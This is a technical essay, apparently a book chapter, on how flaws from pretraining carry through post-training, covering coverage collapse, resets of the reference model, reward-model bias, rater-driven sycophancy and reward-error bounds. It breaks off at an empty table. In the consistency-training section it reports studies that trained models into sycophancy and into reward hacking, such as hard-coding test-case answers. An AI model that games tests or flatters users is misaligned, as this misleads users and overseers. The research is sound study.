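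The averages don't show how much results shift from question to question. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which items a released model gives way on under pressure, after accounting for the released model's answers without pressure. In models that had gone through SFT and DPO, the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85–98%. But in five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error, on a measure that pooled all the forms of pressure. In these five versions, the base model is the $\pi_0$ of the formula, and its pattern of flaws carried through much more clearly.

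## How results depend on what the base model already produces

Two base models can end up with different flaws after identical post-training because each starts out producing a different mix of responses. The reweighting formula captures part of this effect, since it multiplies the starting probabilities. But the formula describes an optimum, and a real run approaches it through many small updates, each of which depends on what the model produces at that point. During these updates, a sound response that the base model often produces can almost disappear.

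### Response coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how readily a model $\pi$ produces the best responses with a quantity called response coverage:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses that earn the highest possible reward on prompt $x$. If a model gives such a response with probability 1/6, it takes six samples on average to see one. Coverage averages this number over prompts, so lower is better. A few hard prompts can dominate it. With a probability of 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the other half, coverage is 501, even though a quarter of all samples are optimal.

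"Optimal" refers only to the reward. If a reward favours agreement with the user, a flattering answer can be the optimal one, and good coverage then means that training will find it quickly. (Whether a reward model scores such answers properly depends partly on the coverage of its own training data, which is a separate matter.)

Coverage limits how often best-of-N can fail. On a prompt where an optimal response has probability $p$, all $N$ samples miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, and $e^{-u} \le 1/u$ for any positive $u$,

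$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN} \le \frac{1}{pN}.$$

The chance of missing, averaged over prompts, is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$. This bound is very loose when good responses are common. With $p = 1/6$ and $N = 60$, it is 6/60, or 10%, while the actual chance is $(5/6)^{60}$, or about 0.002%. The bound is more informative for a mixture of easy and hard prompts. In the example with a coverage of 501, the bound for 1,000 samples is 50% and the actual chance is about 18%, nearly all of it from the hard half.

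### How training can lose the best response

Best-of-N always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from the model in training, whose coverage changes with every update. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that coverage can become exponentially worse even as the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

The proof concerns REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. REINFORCE repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that most increases average reward. The proof uses a single prompt and a toy model with a separate score $\theta_i$ for each response $i$. The model gives response $i$ with probability $\pi(i)$, which is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$.

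| Response | Reward | Probability in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Here ε is the shortfall from the maximum reward that the developer will accept. Coverage starts at 6. Each update changes the scores by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\,\pi(i)\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where α is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A response's score rises if its reward is above average, but the size of the step is proportional to how common the response already is. At ε = 0.01, the average reward starts at 0.49. The best response's score rises at a rate of 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085, and the runner-up's at 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16. The runner-up pulls ahead only because it was more common to begin with.

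The runner-up's lead then grows. Suppose the runner-up has reached 98% probability, with 0.5% left for the best response and 1.5% for the worthless ones. The average reward is about 0.956. The best response still exceeds this average by more than the runner-up does, but its score rises at a rate of only 0.0002, compared with 0.014 for the runner-up. The average reward keeps increasing because probability is moving from worthless responses to a nearly perfect one. The best response only starts to catch up once the worthless responses are extremely rare, and by then it is so rare itself that its score barely moves.

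A KL penalty to the base model does little to prevent this. The penalty replaces $r_i$ with $r_i - \lambda\ln(\pi(i)/\pi_0(i))$, which raises the effective reward of responses that have become rarer than in the base model. But the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward. The runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response and must end up at most half as likely. The regularized optimum multiplies the ratio of the runner-up's probability to the best response's by $e^{-3\varepsilon/\lambda}$, so λ can be at most $3\varepsilon/\ln 4$, or about 2.2ε. At ε = 0.0001, a thousandfold fall in the best response's probability then adds only about 0.0015 to its effective reward, and the update multiplies that increase by the response's tiny probability.

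The theorem shows that, for any penalty λ that still lets the model reach and keep the target, coverage exceeds $\frac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ at some point during training. For ε = 0.001, the probability of the best response falls below about 1 in 390. For ε = 0.0001, it falls below one in ten billion, and training needs at least 57 billion updates at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. Yet best-of-60 sampling from the same base model would find the best response more than 99.99% of the time.

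These figures assume exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. The problem could be worse in practice, because a real training run estimates its gradient from sampled responses, which provide no information about a response that is never sampled.

The bound is weak for moderate targets. At ε = 0.01 it guarantees only that coverage exceeds 1.7, and coverage starts at 6. Collapse can still happen at such targets. In a simulation with a much larger reward gap (1 against 0.8) and a best response that started at 1/16, REINFORCE plateaued for a long time and took 7,364 updates to reach a reward of 0.99. Both the proof and the simulation use a toy model in which no two responses share parameters, so neither establishes how often language models go through the same process.

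The theorem implies that a flawed response can gain on a correct one during training even when the reward favors the correct one. Suppose the best response is a correct answer and the second best is the same answer with an invented citation, which slightly lowers its reward. Under the reweighting formula, the correct answer always gains on the flawed one at the optimum. But if the reward difference is small and the flawed answer starts out more likely, the flawed answer can gain on the correct one for as long as any developer would be willing to train.

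### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose is to keep the KL penalty strong but change what it refers to. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model $\pi_t$ becomes the new reference, and the round aims for

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

A strong penalty keeps this target close to the current model. No response can become much rarer within a round, so the gradient stays informative and each round is easy to solve. The small improvements add up over many rounds. After $t$ exact rounds, the model is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{t r/\lambda}$, and the probability of the best response relative to the runner-up has grown each round. The remaining shortfall in reward is at most $\lambda\ln(\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0})/t$. With a coverage $\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}$ of 6 and $\lambda = 1$, 180 rounds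 bring it below 0.01.

In practice, each round only approximates its target. If every round gets close enough, the theorem guarantees that on most prompts (at least 80% with 250 rounds), every intermediate model gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. In the simulation, resetting the reference every 100 updates cut the number of updates needed to reach a reward of 0.99 from 7,364 to 2,911, and resetting every 10 cut it to 520. The full guarantees, including the one on the number of updates, hold for a model that keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only how to weigh them, a considerable simplification. Several developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of the Kimi models, already reset the reference.

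Resets also remove a limit on drift. A fixed reference keeps the model near the base for the whole run, but $t$ rounds at penalty λ, with a reset between rounds, have the same optimum as a single run at λ/$t$. The flaw in the earlier example starts in 2% of responses and earns one extra point. Five rounds at λ = 1 raise it to 75%, as does one run at λ = 0.2. Because resets help training reach whatever the reward favours, they make an error in the reward more harmful.

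### Why pretraining loss can mislead

Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this average can hide what matters most for post-training. They use a related measure, the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

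where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the pretraining data and $\hat\pi$ is the model. This is the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. Up to a constant, the loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A puts half its probability on gibberish, which makes every real response half as likely as it should be. Its KL divergence from the data is 0.69. Model B is nearly perfect, except that it makes 5% of real responses a thousand times too rare. Its divergence is only 0.30, so its loss is lower. But getting any given response from A takes only about twice as many samples as getting it from the data distribution, while B will hardly ever produce the responses in that 5%. If these include the correct answers to some prompts, post-training will have few correct samples to use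 for those prompts.

Loss also grows with the length of a response, because small errors accumulate from token to token. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence rose in proportion to length while the coverage profile stayed the same. Within a single training run, the divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of best-of-N success at large N. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they could say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Nobody can compute the coverage profile without knowing the true probabilities of the data, which limits its practical use.

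Pretraining loss is still useful when models differ a lot. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned a range of them to solve puzzles. Pretraining loss closely predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 to −0.99 depending on the amount of training. But they measured accuracy on a single attempt, while Chen and colleagues studied rare responses that show up only over many attempts. Before reinforcement learning, loss predicted success over several attempts less well. A developer who wants to know whether a base model can produce a sound alternative to a common error would learn more from sampling it many times than from its loss.

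A model that covers its pretraining data well also covers the mistakes in that data. If 5% of the relevant text repeats a false belief, a model with an excellent coverage profile will readily repeat it too. Post-training therefore starts from a model that produces both the error and the correction, in a ratio that depends on the corpus.

### Which pretraining pattern wins

Most studies of post-training start from models whose pretraining data are secret, so they cannot trace a behaviour to its source. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Nearly all the mixtures contained two collections of mathematical documents. To these they added up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

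- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems with code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary language.

They then applied PPO directly to the base models, without SFT, using grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. Even so, nearly every run converged on a single format, usually within one pass through the problems. Which format a run converged on depended on both the mixture and the size of the model.

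| Solved problems in the mixture | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | OpenMathInstruct1 code | – |

In most runs, training favored the format in which the base model was most accurate. With four repetitions of OpenMathInstruct1, the small base model used that format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM for 28%, but TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and training switched the model to TinyGSM. With eight repetitions, the split was similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but training switched the model to OpenMathInstruct1. This model ended up less accurate than the first, and its accuracy fell towards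 the end of training. The larger model trained on all three sets also moved away from its most accurate format, to ordinary language, which had been its rarest. But it finished with higher accuracy than the small one, so a format that starts out weaker is not always the wrong choice.

The two small models show that samples from the starting model are not always enough to predict the outcome of post-training. Their outputs looked much the same beforehand, but opposite formats became dominant. Repeating the data must have changed something in the weights that did not show up in the initial frequencies, such as how easily each format could improve.

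The reweighting formula would not predict such complete convergence either. Suppose that on some question 20% of the OpenMathInstruct1 answers and 40% of the TinyGSM answers are correct. Correct answers in the two formats then make up 12.4% and 11.2% of the total. Because they all earn the same reward, they keep that ratio at the optimum, and the formats end up nearly equally common however small λ is. A real model could converge further for two reasons. Updates favour whatever is already common, as in coverage collapse, and a preference for a format can spread from some questions to the rest. If it does spread, even a modest advantage in accuracy may be enough for that format to dominate.

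A stronger KL penalty slowed the shift toward TinyGSM-style answers. When Zhao and colleagues raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01 for the small model trained on all three sets, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy on the first attempt was about the same. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts held steady, whereas with the weaker penalty that share had declined late in training. Results also depended on the training method. GRPO still converged on TinyGSM at the higher λ, while expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original base model on its own correct answers, shifted the mix only mildly. Expert iteration was also less accurate, staying below 45% on one mixture after three iterations, where PPO had reached 60%.

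Training also made habits within the dominant format more uniform. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into its code and settled on one style of quotation mark. These habits are harmless, but they became more common even though the reward did not directly favour them. An error or bias that was common in the data behind the dominant format might spread in the same way, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

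*Echo Chamber* gives unusually strong evidence that pretraining determines which patterns RL can amplify, because the team controlled the pretraining data. The evidence is weaker for large assistants, which are trained on far more varied data and normally go through SFT before RL.

### Does training only select among existing behaviours?

The convergence in *Echo Chamber* fits a broader claim that reinforcement learning adds little and mostly makes a model choose more consistently among things it could already do. The evidence usually comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the base models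 were ahead once $k$ reached the hundreds and could solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@64 of nearly 100%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, pass@64 falls to 50%, and response coverage goes from 3.3 to infinity.

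Other papers report smaller gains of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample.

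A few tokens can also account for much of the difference in accuracy between the two models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by inserting the trained model's choice of token at a few uncertain points in the base model's output. Another study it cites recovered much of the gain in Qwen3 with an opening cue such as "Alright". This suggests that a few tokens may also determine whether a response is flawed, so the rate of a flaw could change greatly without a large change to the model.

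Pass@k is a seriously limited test of what a model can do, however. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a large sampling budget will eventually produce accidental successes when the answer is easy to guess. If a model guesses right 1% of the time without understanding the problem, its pass@256 is 92%, which makes the base model look more capable than it is. Small samples can miss problems that the base model is able to solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. A base model that solves a problem one time in ten would get all eight wrong 43% of the time. The test should therefore tend to overcount new knowledge, yet the study found little of it. It attributed most gains to finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably.

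### Evidence for improvement beyond selection

Pass@k compares two finished models, so it cannot show how one became the other. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied that process in *Select and Improve* by teaching strategies to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and observing how reinforcement learning affected them. The task was arithmetic with relabelled numbers, which made the model's existing mathematical habits less useful. In evaluation problems, the model starts from a known number and applies a series of steps, so working forwards is natural. In inversion problems, it gets the result and must find the starting number, so working backwards is natural.

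SFT on problems of two to five steps taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do either at random. All three scored about 80%. They were then trained with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, and none developed a new strategy. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, and each made essentially no progress on the type of problem that did not suit its strategy. The mixed model reached at least 95% on both types because it learned to match the strategy to the problem.

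This selection is more useful than the kind in *Echo Chamber*, where one format replaced the others. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used evaluation problems for 90% of the training set, the model worked forwards 90% of the time and was still nearly perfect on both types of problem. A behaviour can therefore become much more common after training because the prompts call for it, so a higher frequency alone does not mean that the model has lost an alternative.

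Selection explained only part of the improvement. The models also made fewer mistakes after choosing the right strategy, and backward reasoning on inversion problems improved at pass@k as well as on the first attempt. This happened only when the training problems were harder than those in SFT. Because the team had planted the strategies, it could measure the choice of method separately from its execution, which pass@k cannot do. The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether new methods would emerge in a larger model or in a run longer than 500 to 1,000 steps.

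Other work supports a stronger form of improvement. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts the work of Yue and colleagues with ProRL, which argues that prolonged training makes some problems solvable that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. ProRL periodically reset its reference model, which should help according to the theory of coverage collapse, but this doesn't prove that the resets caused the improvement. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$, which they had never practised.

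Qu suggests that the two sides are describing models with different starting abilities. If a model already produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that the model sometimes succeeds. If it lacks the skills, reinforcement learning alone will not teach them. In tests on three small models, some checkpoints could perform every component skill reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training in combining the skills, they began to learn.

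*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an artificial world where an agent's prior beliefs sometimes conflict with its evidence. The base models hedged between the two in the way their training data did. Reinforcement learning turned the hedging into firm decisions, and sided with the evidence in cases where it should win. But it taught a new action only after a run had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded, a number that the researchers could calculate in advance. Correcting a flaw would presumably face the same requirement, since the sound response has to turn up and earn its reward. (The reverse case, a flaw too rare to be sampled, creates a different difficulty.)

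### When a correct reward reinforces an error

Chess allows a closer look than language because a researcher can list every legal move and calculate how likely the model is to play it. Shen and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of moves, and sorted the changes into three main types. In the first, the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely. In the second, which they call tail discovery, the correct move rose into the top three from a probability below 5%. In the third, it stayed outside the top three while the wrong move the model had preferred became even more likely.

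The first type dominated on easy puzzles. On hard ones, both tail discovery and the reinforcement of wrong moves became more common. This helps explain why first-attempt accuracy kept rising while the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts hardly changed, except in the smallest of the four models compared.

Shen and colleagues present tail discovery as evidence that training does more than sharpen existing preferences. It does rule out the simplest form of sharpening, in which every probability is raised to the same power and renormalized, and they found that this rule fitted the changes only moderately well. But a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 attempts almost half the time, so raising its probability still amplifies something the model already did. Their comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether the move came from pretraining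 or SFT.

The reinforced errors are more relevant to what happens to a base model's flaws during fine-tuning. The reward was always correct, so wrong moves earned nothing. Under the reweighting formula, if any other response earns more, a response with zero reward can only become less likely. The reward on the test puzzles therefore cannot explain why wrong moves became more likely there, and those puzzles were not in the training set anyway. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to put more probability on its top move on puzzles where that move was good, and then did the same on puzzles where it was bad. If so, even a perfect reward can amplify an error that is already the model's top response, particularly on prompts where it rarely produces the correct answer.

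## Errors that enter through the reward signal

Flaws from pretraining can reach the finished model through the reward as well as through the starting probabilities $\pi_0$. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, often one that has already had some post-training, so the reward model's scores can reflect preferences that no rater expressed. Developers also tend to have raters compare responses from the model being trained, so that model's tendencies determine which responses the raters can choose from.

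### Values that reward models inherit

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models score responses differently even when trained on the same comparisons, so they must learn from more than what raters want. The team tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gives a complete ranking without sampling. There were 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

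They summarized the rankings using two word lists that psychologists had validated. One contains 263 words related to agency (pursuing individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (forming and keeping relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). The other has 2,040 words on authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the rankings reflect more than how common each word is. The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to Gemma-based models, since their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency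 words, 3.7 against 2.3 on average. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

The results for moral themes were less clear. On the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both sets of questions, so part of that difference may have little to do with values.

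Christian and colleagues found the agency–communion split in the language models too. When they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the list, the split appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. They also treated the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other, and weighted it so that tokens neither model would produce did not dominate. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size. The evidence that the split goes back to pretraining is more limited, since it comes from one pair of small models.

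### How much preference data reduces the difference

The public reward models differ in their training data as well as their origins. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of the same two small models, using identical settings and comparisons for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and subsets of another, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons.

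During training on the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through. The Gemma-based model came to score words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. Among the finished models, the gap was smaller with more data, and the source of the data made little difference. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

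The plateau is hard to reconcile with the benefit of larger datasets, because it came after about 50,000 comparisons, before the run had finished its first pass through the data. The plateau may not be general, since the training curve comes from one question and one pair of models. The team also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference.

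Training on 100,000 comparisons is not enough for every model. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with the Llama or Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a regularizer to preserve the original models' ability to generate text, which may also have preserved their biases.

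A preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is not an error, but a real flaw could follow the same route, and it would matter most when the reward model and the model in training share it. Suppose the learned reward is $r_h + \kappa\log\pi_0$, where $r_h$ is what raters want and the second term is an inherited preference for text that was already likely. The reweighting formula then gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+\kappa/\lambda}\, e^{r_h(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

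At κ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is 3. If raters are indifferent between two one-word answers, a wrong answer that starts at 60% probability ends at 77%, and one that starts at 40% falls to 23%. Such an inherited preference has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. Bai and colleagues saw this effect in the gender biases of their RLHF models, although a reward could produce the same pattern in other ways.

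### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

Raters have biases of their own, and Shapira and colleagues worked out how these enter the reward. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, cannot create a reward gap between the groups. Only mixed pairs can, in which $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. The bias in those pairs is the average log-odds that agreement wins:

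$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right].$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula linking scores to choices, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference in their rewards. Averaged over mixed pairs, this makes $B$ the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If agreement wins 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At λ = 0.2, this multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, which would raise a 10% rate of sycophancy to 46%. The averaged responses come from the starting model, so $B$ depends on both the raters and the quality of the arguments that model generates for each side.

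Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without producing a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09. By Shapira and colleagues' result, weak optimization would then reduce sycophancy. The optimization would have to be very weak, however, because sycophancy rises in this example at any λ below about 10, as optimization soon discards the bad response and keeps the other nine.

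The result also assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. When they do not fit, the gap is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where ε is the average error in the fitted win probabilities and all win probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an error of two percentage points, the correction is 0.22. A 60% preference for agreement would still guarantee a positive gap, but a 55% preference would not.

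Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that these labels produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters.

### What a preference label leaves out

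*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a more general problem caused by the same arrangement. In its example, doctors and laypeople write their own prompts. Doctors ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to reward jargon in medical answers generally, even though it improves them only for doctors. The rater's expertise is a confounder because it affects both which responses appear and which one the rater prefers. Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, although raters will still disagree.

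Confounding can also come from the responses. A label records which response is better but not why, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) puts its information content at one bit or less. Suppose the more accurate response in every pair also sounds more confident, and the reward adds $a$ for an accurate response and $b$ for a confident one. The labels determine only the sum. If $a + b = 2$, a reward model with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ fits the labels as well as one with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. But the two models rank an accurate, hesitant response and a confident, wrong one in opposite orders.

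When preference labels don't determine how a reward model scores a response, its pretraining can. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less, but they disagreed much more about responses that one of them had ranked best. Other reward models from the same pretraining run tended to score such a response highly too, while those from different runs scored it markedly lower. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs made different choices more than half the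 time. The effect of the pretraining run persisted in larger models, and disagreement grew during RLHF, particularly when λ, the weight on the KL penalty, was low.

Preference data usually come from the model being trained. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can therefore reinforce a bias that happens to accompany the model's better answers.

More labels of the same kind cannot separate features that always occur together. One remedy is to ask raters for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning* did this for comparisons between sequences of actions, and its reward models relied much less on irrelevant features than those trained with existing methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead adds approximate counterfactuals to the training data. These are versions of an answer altered to separate real quality from the features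 that usually accompany it. Both approaches depend on a person or model identifying the right features.

### When the signal is the model's own agreement

Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers across samples, answer formats or versions of a prompt, without using raters. Consistency is poor evidence of correctness when a model is usually wrong. For example, an error that appears in 60% of samples wins a majority vote of 11 samples 75% of the time.

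Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how such methods affect existing flaws. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave. For sycophancy, they used about 20 examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct greatest common divisor, then checked whether it also confirmed wrong ones. For reward hacking, they used examples of gaming an evaluation, such as hard-coding the answers to test cases. Each model then produced labels for new prompts by one of five methods, such as keeping the most confident of three responses or revising its own draft, and was trained on those labels. The table gives the average change in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B over 25 runs.

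| Flaw | Started from base model | Started from instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Reliance on accidental cues | −0.3 | +1.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement strengthens coherent behaviours and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts to game a test varied widely. Labels from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

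In their control experiment, training on one unselected response per prompt lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7), averaged over four models. The fall in reward hacking may therefore come more from training on self-generated text than from agreement. Selecting or revising responses does seem to have raised sycophancy. At 70 billion parameters, however, reward hacking rose by 23 points, although that result comes from only ten runs.

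Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the instruction-tuned model from the rise in sycophancy. But the two starting models differ by all of Meta's post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. They also note that earlier consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. Here the method entrenched sycophancy because it trained the model to copy answers that were often already sycophantic.

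### Bounds on the damage from reward error

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still mislead a model that has moved away from them. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r^*$ the true one, $D_{\text{train}}$ the distribution of prompts and responses that the reward model learned from, and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the trained language model produces. Then

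$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[\hat r - r^*]\right| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\|D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[(\hat r-r^*)^2\right]}.$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data, and the factor before it is the chi-squared coverage coefficient. If $w$ is the ratio of a response's probability under $D_\theta$ to its probability under $D_{\text{train}}$, then $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $w^2$ over the training data. The bound follows from writing the left side as the average of $w(\hat r - r^*)$ over the same data and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

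Suppose a flaw appears in 1% of the reward model's data, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 but makes no other errors. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05. If optimization then makes the flaw appear in half of all responses, the coverage coefficient is about 5.02, and the bound on average error under the new distribution is about 0.251, just above the actual 0.25. A rare flaw can therefore have a large effect on training while barely affecting the reward model's measured accuracy.

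Tang and colleagues also bound the coefficient from above by the product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for new responses. If the trained model produces something that $D_{\text{train}}$ never contains, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee. Developers cannot compute the error term from comparisons alone, because it requires the true reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the damage differently, by comparing the true reward after optimizing $\hat r$ with the true reward after optimizing $r^*$. The two optima differ by a simple factor:

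$$\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{r^*}(y\mid x)\, e^{(\hat r - r^*)/\lambda}.$$

The team concludes that the loss from a faulty reward grows as λ shrinks, but this depends on whether the error changes which response ranks highest. Suppose a sound response and a flawed one start out equally likely, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The table shows how much true reward is lost when the reward model overrates the flawed response.

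| Flawed response overrated by | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
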